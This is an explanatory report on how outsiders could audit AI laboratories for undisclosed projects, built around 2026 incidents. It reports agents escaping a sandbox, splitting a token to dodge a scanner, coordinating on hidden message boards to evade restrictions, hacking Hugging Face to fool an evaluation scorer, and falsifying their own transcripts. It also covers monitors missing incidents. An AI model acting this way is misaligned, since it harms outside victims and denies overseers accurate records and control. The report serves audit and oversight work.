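# Auditing AI research organisations for undisclosed projects

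## What counts as an undisclosed AI project

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models and sell access to some of them. Most of the work happens before any product appears, and some models are never released. Outsiders usually learn of this work when the company chooses to describe it or when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents involving models that the public could not use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* discusses both. In one, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Someone investigating such an incident may have to find out what else the laboratory is running.

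An undisclosed project is a model, training run, deployment or line of research that an organisation has not revealed to a body that has, or claims, a right to know about it. The body might be a regulator with statutory powers, an outside assessor with a contract, or the organisation's own board. The definition includes claimed rights because a company and its assessor may disagree about how much the assessor is allowed to see. The general public is rarely such a body, so a model can be unreleased without being undisclosed. For example, OpenAI stated publicly on 18 November 2026 that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026).

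### Four kinds of non-disclosure

Most secrecy in an AI company is ordinary and lawful. A laboratory that begins a large training run for its next model without telling outsiders is only keeping a trade secret, provided no law or contract requires it to disclose the run. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of such a run among the things competitors could learn from details of a company's models and computing power. It proposes that companies give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties and publish only summaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also accepts that many details relevant to safety and security should stay confidential, and proposes that independent auditors examine them under secrecy terms. Under either scheme, a company can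 keep a project secret from its rivals and still disclose it fully to a regulator, trusted third party or auditor.

A failure to report is different because the company owed somebody the information. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A company that misses a quarter because two departments each expected the other to file has broken this duty without hiding anything. A vague summary would be harder to fault because the law sets no minimum content, according to Transformer. A company could perhaps leave out a particular model without breaking the law.

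Concealment takes deliberate steps. For example, a company might rename a training run so that it looks like routine maintenance, then give an outside assessor the altered list of runs. The best documented real cases come from weapons inspection.

Staff may also hide work from their own leadership, or bypass the internal checks through which leadership would have learned of it. In August 2024, two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, alleged in a letter to Californian policymakers that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in breach of the company's internal safety procedures. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) lists the letter among earlier warnings from insiders. The alleged breach is only a loose example, because it does not prove that the company's leaders were unaware of what had happened.

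Undisclosed projects can also include work that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do without their managers' knowledge. From May 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for programmers to exchange tactics for getting round the company's restrictions and masking their behaviour, according to the Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the messages, thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI had wanted this. Managers can therefore be wrong when they declare in good faith that no such activity exists, and an auditor who relies on their declaration will repeat the mistake.

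One project can pass through several of these categories. A lawful secret becomes a failure to report once a reporting deadline passes, and it becomes concealment when somebody knowingly gives an assessor a false answer.

### What a laboratory does, and what records it leaves

The central activity is the training run, the computation that produces or changes a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and is rewarded for success. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. It leaves job logs from the software that assigns chips to tasks, saved copies of the partly trained model, lists of data, and bills for chips, electricity or rented machines.

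Besides the large runs, researchers conduct many small experiments to test ideas before the company commits to them. These leave the same kinds of records in smaller amounts, often under file names that only the person who chose them understood. An outsider would probably need a long time to sort them, and an innocent experiment can look much like the early stage of a larger project.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can also count as an undisclosed project. Earlier work mostly reserved the term for systems available only to the developer's own staff. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. The broader definition is better for an audit because a company could use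 a model it sells openly for a purpose it has never disclosed. Internal use is growing fast. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal code had grown a hundredfold within six months, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes over 80% of its code.

Internal deployment leaves code in repositories, staff messages, and transcripts of what an agent did and sometimes the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives an unusually concrete example of such records. The company had an unreleased model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's rules called for a pull request, a proposed change to the shared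 code on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and filed the pull request. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other contestants had already seen the code, and six later record submissions cite it.

In a second episode, a scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two fragments and reassembled them while the program ran. It wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A transcript this explicit is valuable evidence, and if the company deletes it, an investigator cannot count on recreating it by rerunning the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the problem sessions to test new safeguards, it cautioned that the model would not necessarily repeat the same actions, partly because of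 randomness and partly because the reconstructed environment was imperfect.

Chip suppliers, cloud providers and sites such as GitHub keep copies of records that the laboratory cannot quietly alter. Job logs, transcripts and staff messages are normally stored on systems the laboratory controls, so outsiders can see them only if the laboratory consents or is legally compelled to share them.

### Why public products reveal little

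Customers and researchers can test a released model, and companies often respond when problems become visible. Internal deployment gives outsiders no comparable signal, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and legal obligations apply mainly at external release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on the subject, repeatedly warns of a significant information gap about what companies run internally.

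OpenAI's speedrun model illustrates the gap. In May 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. About two months later it disclosed that the same model had escaped its sandbox, and that it had suspended internal access and since restored it in limited form. By Transformer's count, at least ten weeks passed between the GitHub incident and its disclosure. During that time, anyone following OpenAI's products and announcements would have known that the model existed and was good at mathematics, but would have had no reason to suspect the escape or the changes to internal access.

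*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and described a debate over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and deploy them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases.

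Portfolio noted that the account contains no comparable series of measurements, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the warnings are. Part of the account has public support. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased "research" version of Claude, and proofs for hundreds of problems that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to generate. These results are good evidence that strong internal models exist, but they don't show how many there are or what else they are used for. The report is also not evidence of concealment, because the quoted claims don't include an allegation that either company hid a model from a body with a right to know about it.

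In his *Science* piece *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems. But he wrote that nobody outside those laboratories could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

### What an audit must establish

To find that a laboratory concealed a project, an investigator must establish that the project existed, that the laboratory should have disclosed it, and that the non-disclosure was deliberate. Technical records can prove that the project existed. To prove the duty to disclose, the investigator needs the text of a law or contract and the date it began to apply to the project. Intent depends on what particular people knew and chose. A job log can show that somebody labelled a large training run "test", but not whether they did so out of carelessness or to hide the run.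 To establish that, the investigator needs messages, minutes, instructions to rename or delete files, conflicting versions of one document, or interviews with those involved.

In the German wiki case, there is good evidence that a project existed, but it is less clear whether OpenAI had a duty to disclose it. The researchers found more than 15,000 edits. About half the users had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. This combination is hard to explain away, even though anyone can pick a misleading username. On the question of disclosure, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident, which leaves open whether OpenAI owed the information to anyone else.

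The only evidence about intent comes from conflicting accounts. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. The spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had discouraged investigation, a denial NDTV also reports. The correspondence between the investigators and the lawyers might settle this dispute, but more server logs would not.

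A late disclosure is weak evidence of motive on its own, but it is a reason to ask who chose the date and why. In late July 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four companies disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last.

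An investigator may also find nothing, and the value of that result depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden project. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that a hidden project exists, and *d* the chance that the search would find it if it did. Assuming the search never raises a false alarm, then after an empty search the chance that a project exists is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 20%, an empty search that would catch nine projects in ten lowers the chance to about 2%, while one that would catch one in ten lowers it only to about 18%.

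In practice nobody knows *d* precisely, but an investigator can ask which records the project would have left, whether the search covered them, and whether the company chose what to show. Searches can miss relevant records. No automated monitoring caught the wiki activity, for example; two outsiders found it while searching the open web for unauthorised agent behaviour (Stan, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, 2026). A company may also limit what an assessor sees. Apollo Research, an outside assessor at OpenAI, complained in December 2026 that the company had limited its evaluation to part of one model's training. OpenAI called the complaint a misrepresentation. Nightingale, the safety nonprofit that Von Arx heads, expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el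 alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues account for this problem in their scale of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The best practice the researchers found in early 2026 corresponds to the lowest level, where the reliability of a clean report still depends largely on the company's honesty.

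As far as public records show, nobody has completed an audit meant to find a concealed project at an AI company. Recent AI investigations include parts of the procedure for such an audit, and other parts come from comparison with weapons inspections. The same questions apply to all these investigations and inspections: what started the inquiry, who carried it out, what access and records the investigators had, how they told concealed work from ordinary research, what stayed confidential, and what they could conclude.

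## How the 2026 intrusions were traced to AI companies

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, began the inquiry into it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company did not know which model powered them. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

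### What each company held

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than days. It produced a timeline and a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and it separated real damage from decoys.

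A second set of records came from a third party's computer that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of a longer reconstruction that Hugging Face published in late July. By then the company had recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and matched them with its own server logs. Some of the actions were submissions to an evaluation. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets whose names suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. The agents were probably looking for answers to a test they were taking, but many laboratories could run these tests. The summary was also published after OpenAI's admission, so it can't show how much of this Hugging Face had understood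 on 16 July.

OpenAI had records of the agents' runs and of activity inside its own network, but had missed several warnings in them. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board, and also noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that an internal software service had an unauthorised administrator. They took the service offline, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating with each other.

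### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. If Hugging Face had asked then whether OpenAI was the attacker, OpenAI would probably have denied it in good faith.

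Two days later another alert went off inside OpenAI's research network. Nothing about it pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been leaving files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that, while investigating and responding to its own breach, it had already replaced two of them and had found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

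The shared credentials alone would have been weaker evidence than they may seem, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where a different intruder could have found them too. According to OpenAI's report, the overlap made a common incident possible, and the server name and the storage account strengthened the connection. All three would be unlikely to match in two unrelated attacks.

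The first public statement from OpenAI (2026) credited the company's own security team with discovering the activity. That is fair for the activity in OpenAI's network, but the connection with Hugging Face was discovered through the exchange on 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for a week.

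Once OpenAI knew where to look, it found details in its run records that Hugging Face's logs could not provide. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which carried out most of the activity and was used by only a few staff. OpenAI first called the research model a "pre-release model", then clarified on 28 July that it had never intended to release it. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving this family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down another little-used version. An outside auditor should therefore be cautious about any list of models that a company supplies, because OpenAI's first count was incomplete even though it had full access to its own systems and strong reasons to be thorough.

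The review also found smaller intrusions. On 28 July OpenAI reported that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the attack, and for a few more accounts in other evaluations. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, separately examined how the agents had behaved.

### Look-back reviews at other companies

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to conduct a look-back review, a search of stored records for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review in unusual detail. Starting on 23 July, the company searched the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations.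 The incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 searched. All six came from tests built by the testing company Irregular, in which a configuration error had left internet access open.

Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed the intrusions. An investigator who waits for a victim to complain, as happened with Hugging Face, would have missed both cases.

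Anthropic's first search missed an incident because the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. According to a later Anthropic assessment, an initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for closer review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

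This result is much stronger than the first one, but Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that the initial scan passed over, and milder incidents may remain among those it did review. Claude can also misread transcripts. When Anthropic tested new monitoring tools on the first three incidents, one type would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole exercise as simulated. The assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

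Anthropic searched for internet access, which leaves recognisable traces. An undisclosed training run might involve no forbidden access, so the same search could miss it.

Much less is public about how Meta and Google searched their records. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. According to Fortune (2026), Mann's outlet, The Information, reported the case first. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Official inquiries followed, and Blunt Rochester's Senate office (2026) called for federal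 disclosure obligations in a letter.

Google's case took longer to emerge. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed this only after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google argued that it did not need to announce the intrusions because Gemini had stopped on its own each time and the safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did make sure the three companies knew.

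Google and Meta may well have learned of their incidents because Anthropic went looking for its own. The three companies shared a supplier, Irregular, which did not know about the configuration error until Anthropic found it. Irregular says it told all the affected laboratories in late July.

| Company | Breach | When the company knew | Public disclosure | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
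| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | The victim's announcement, then an exchange of records |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | Its own review |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | 9 September | Its own second search |
| Meta | Unclear | Late July, if not before | 5 August | A press report |
| Google | May | Late July, if not before | 18 September | A press report |

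The date of Anthropic's fourth disclosure comes from Infosecurity Magazine. At Anthropic, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew of the intrusions. At Google, about seven weeks passed between Irregular's notice and the public confirmation. Better monitoring would shorten delays in detection, but only a reporting duty or outside pressure is likely to shorten delays in disclosure.

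In another case, an intruder entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, ten to fifteen weeks later. The dates alone don't show whether those responsible found out late or waited to report it.

### What outside traces can show

Traces left at a victim can show when an attack happened, what the intruder wanted, and which machines and accounts it used, but the owners of those machines and accounts may have had nothing to do with the attack. The storage account that helped connect the two investigations in July belonged to someone whose credentials were already exposed online. The computer that the agents used as a base belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. An investigator who stopped at either owner would have accused a bystander. The name of OpenAI's server was a better clue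 because it led one step closer to the source of the attack.

Identifying the model is harder. In its first announcement, Hugging Face left open whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Even a distinctive writing style in the agents' notes would at best suggest a family of models, and a customer or a thief might be running them rather than the developer. Two models that do the same thing are also hard to tell apart in the victim's logs. During the July attack, a GPT-5.6 agent repeated a technique that the research model had already used, and from outside both would have looked like one intruder. OpenAI needed its internal records of which model was behind each run to tell them apart.

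Two intrusions by the same company can also look like a single campaign. OpenAI found that agents in an unrelated research project had used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, and it has no evidence of a connection to the July attack. Without the run records, an investigator might reasonably have treated the two as one attack and dated its start six weeks too early.

### Screening several laboratories

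If no laboratory comes forward, an investigator has to work from a list of candidates. The first step is to ask all of them to preserve their network logs, transcripts and job records for the relevant dates, since companies may routinely delete old logs. The investigator then asks each laboratory the same questions: whether it ran this evaluation on those dates, whether its machines contacted this storage service, and which models were running at the time.

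The investigator should withhold some details, such as exactly which credentials the intruder took, because a laboratory that reports finding them in its own files could hardly have guessed them. It also helps to ask how each laboratory searched, and to have it run the same search on an incident it already knows about, since a search that misses a known incident will probably miss others. Where possible, the investigator should compare the laboratories' answers with records from cloud and storage companies.

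An example with invented error rates shows how far such screening can go. Suppose that one of 20 laboratories is responsible and that all are equally likely at the start. A test flags the responsible laboratory 90% of the time and wrongly flags an innocent one 5% of the time. Before the test, the odds that a particular laboratory is responsible are 1 to 19. A flag is 18 times as likely for the responsible laboratory as for an innocent one (0.90 / 0.05), so it raises the odds to 18 to 19, a probability of 18/37, or about 49%.

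The figure is this low, despite the test's apparent accuracy, because the 19 innocent laboratories will produce 0.95 false flags on average, against 0.9 correct ones. A second, independent positive test multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 19, raising the probability to about 94%.

The 49% applies when the investigator has only the flagged laboratory's result. If all 20 laboratories take the test and it flags only one, the probability for that laboratory is 90%. If it flags two, the probability for each is 47.5%. So it is worth testing all 20 before confronting anyone.

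In practice, the second test is rarely independent of the first. Suppose the first test is whether a laboratory contacted the storage service, and the second is whether it was running hacking evaluations that week. An innocent laboratory that does a lot of security research could easily fail both. Shared suppliers cause the same problem, as when Irregular's configuration error affected several companies. If an innocent laboratory that fails the first test has a 50% chance of failing the second, rather than 5%, the probability that a laboratory failing both was responsible is only about 63%.

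A single flaw can also let the responsible laboratory pass both tests, for instance if both rely on a log that is incomplete or altered. The company may not be responsible for the alteration. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents in the July attack had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

One very specific match is usually stronger evidence than several loose ones. A withheld detail might turn up in an innocent laboratory's files once in 10,000 cases, while the responsible laboratory would find it 90% of the time. If so, a single match raises the probability that a laboratory was responsible from 5% to 99.8%.

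These figures assume that the source is on the list. It might be a laboratory nobody thought of, a customer misusing a commercial model, or a criminal group running an open-weight one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the source is not among the 20 listed laboratories. Each laboratory then starts with a 2.5% chance of being the source, which rises to about 32% after one positive test and about 89% after two independent positive tests. If all 20 test negative on the first test, the chance that the source is elsewhere rises from 50% to about 90%. If the source had to be on the list, the same result could only mean that the test had missed the responsible laboratory.

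## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After the attack was traced to OpenAI, the company did much of the work of examining its own records and said it had help from the security company CrowdStrike, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. The two groups wanted to understand the agents' motives, not find a hidden project, but they described their access and its gaps in enough detail to show what an outside auditor would face.

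### Terms of the inquiry

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as the investigators. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and began work at its offices that evening, expecting to finish in two days. OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August, which brought the total to six days.

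The agreement set seven questions. The investigators were to find out which models took part and whether OpenAI used them internally or only tested them, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

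METR had published a broader plan for such inquiries the day before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted the inquiries to establish what motives lay behind an AI system's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover the role of training, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

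OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives it as 7–13 July, which is closer to what the investigators could examine, because almost every transcript they saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal software services that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both supported the end date. Checking the start date was outside the investigation's scope.

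METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

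These terms were better than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, it had to submit its post for OpenAI's approval under a nondisclosure agreement. The terms published in 2026 mention a right to remove information but no right to block the whole report.

### What the investigators saw

The agents had turned the internal software service into a message board. OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of 1.2 million entries from the board and said it had made the copy on 20 July. Most entries were fragments of files, and the full set amounted to just over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

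The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The part of the service that held the board contained about 20 million entries, and the investigators directly received only those with a prefix that the agents used for messages. They checked the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication. This arrangement is reasonable with a cooperative company, but in an audit for concealed work, the employee running the search might be involved in the concealment.

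Without the internal records, outsiders would have struggled to correct a mistake about the agents' motive. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find agents stealing the answers to their test. In fact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The unreleased research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

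### How the records grew

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then the 1.2 million board entries late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the records were.

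On 3 August the outside investigators sent OpenAI a list of the wider records they would need to settle the matter. They also offered to proceed with the records they had if they could describe the limits of that evidence. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling everything would take substantially longer. If OpenAI had then published the report, the public would have received an account based on a small part of the evidence.

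During the second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, which by then numbered about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. To see how much this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators found only three of the agents that had written them in the transcripts. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six.

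Fifteen messages are too few for a firm estimate. Finding three authors out of 15 is compatible with a true share between about 4% and 48%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI therefore repeated the test with around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity. The estimate is more credible because it reflected badly on OpenAI's own selection. OpenAI responded by inviting the investigators back to analyse a fuller set.

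For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. These were all the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's name followed by the message prefix. The investigators again drew 100 random messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in the new collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

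The new records also changed the findings. Cotra writes that the team discovered the agents' extensive efforts to manipulate their own transcripts only on its second-to-last day, the first day of the third visit. An earlier search for deceptive behaviour had missed the agents' successful tampering. A report published after the second visit would probably have included much less about the reliability of the transcripts.

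### Why the selection rule matters

A company that chooses records by their relevance to an incident will mostly find what it already understands about the incident. OpenAI's first selection shows that this can happen without dishonesty. It is a much bigger problem in a search for concealed work, because the company's judgement of what is relevant is in doubt. If an auditor asks for "all records connected with project A", a company that is hiding project B can answer truthfully and hand over nothing about B.

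A mechanical rule leaves less room for this. Anyone can read OpenAI's second rule and see what it should return, and another person with access could rerun it and compare the totals. An auditor looking for hidden projects could similarly ask for every job above a certain size between two dates, whatever its name or purpose.

The rule does not prove that the company followed it. The investigators could check whether the collection was complete because they had a second set of records, the message board, that should have matched it. If OpenAI had left out an agent's transcripts, the agent's messages would have remained on the board with no matching transcripts. A dishonest company could have deleted both, but other agents' replies to the missing messages might have revealed the deletion. The check would be stronger with records outside OpenAI's control, such as Hugging Face's server logs.

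OpenAI's rule also excluded material, since it covered only one test, one message board and one week. The random messages were a good check on who had used the board, but they could not be used to find agents that had never used it. The investigators found signs that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though they thought this was a small minority of the relevant traffic.

### Evidence that was lost or locked away

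OpenAI replaced the compromised software service on 6 July, which it says erased every message then on the board. The repair was sensible and came five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, but it left the investigators with only one transcript from before 6 July, which they had specifically requested. In that transcript, an agent discovers that other agents are already using a board to help each other. The investigators had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

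Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the board on 6 July, so nobody outside could have asked the company to preserve it. Only a routine practice of copying systems before repairing them would have saved the messages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal reporting systems that collect extensive data on near-misses as well as accidents. Under a similar system for AI companies, unauthorised administrator access might have counted as a near-miss and led somebody to make a copy.

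The later records also had weaknesses. Many transcripts had small gaps, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, apparently as small tests. The investigators therefore could not rule out changes they had missed.

The investigators also had no access to the research model, which was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI stated that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, and an encrypted copy may still be useful as evidence one day. But the investigators could only read about the model. They could not test, for instance, whether it would still cheat when given a solvable task.

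Being able to run a model would also help in an audit for undisclosed work. If a company claims that a particular model produced a set of transcripts, an auditor could give that model similar tasks and see whether it has the same abilities and habits. The match would never be exact, but a large difference would be a reason to ask whether the company had named the right model. The best arrangement is probably to keep a sealed copy of the model and let investigators run it on an isolated machine under supervision.

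### Reading the transcripts with AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the three investigators could not read them in six days. They relied on AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the records and pick out passages for them to check. At first, filters against hacking blocked some of this work, as they had blocked Hugging Face's own analysis in July. OpenAI then gave the investigators a version without those filters.

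The AI agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The AI agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the write-up was perhaps too harsh.

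GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught no deliberate lies in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed one. They thought a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, though nobody could have read that much material in the time available. In an audit for concealed work, relying on the company's own model would be harder to justify, since the company could have trained it to overlook certain things. A model from another developer would avoid that conflict of interest, and auditors could plant a few known examples in the records to see whether it finds them.

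### Was the inquiry independent?

Some readers of the report objected that OpenAI had too much control over the inquiry for it to be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records, could remove information, and could choose not to invite the investigators back. It also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of the drafts, and the investigators made changes in response.

The investigators concede in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their main claims and conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked, and call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

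Both sides have a good case. The investigators had little power to insist on better terms, and if they had refused, the public might well have been left with only OpenAI's account. They also won real improvements, most importantly the larger set of transcripts. But OpenAI provided more records when asked politely, and a company that is hiding something would not. The procedure worked because OpenAI cooperated, so it offers little guidance on what to do when a company refuses.

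Pressure to stay on good terms probably affects the report's tone and emphasis more than its numbers, since the report explains how the investigators reached most of their figures. But the pressure does make missing criticism harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether it reflects a lack of evidence, a redaction or tact.

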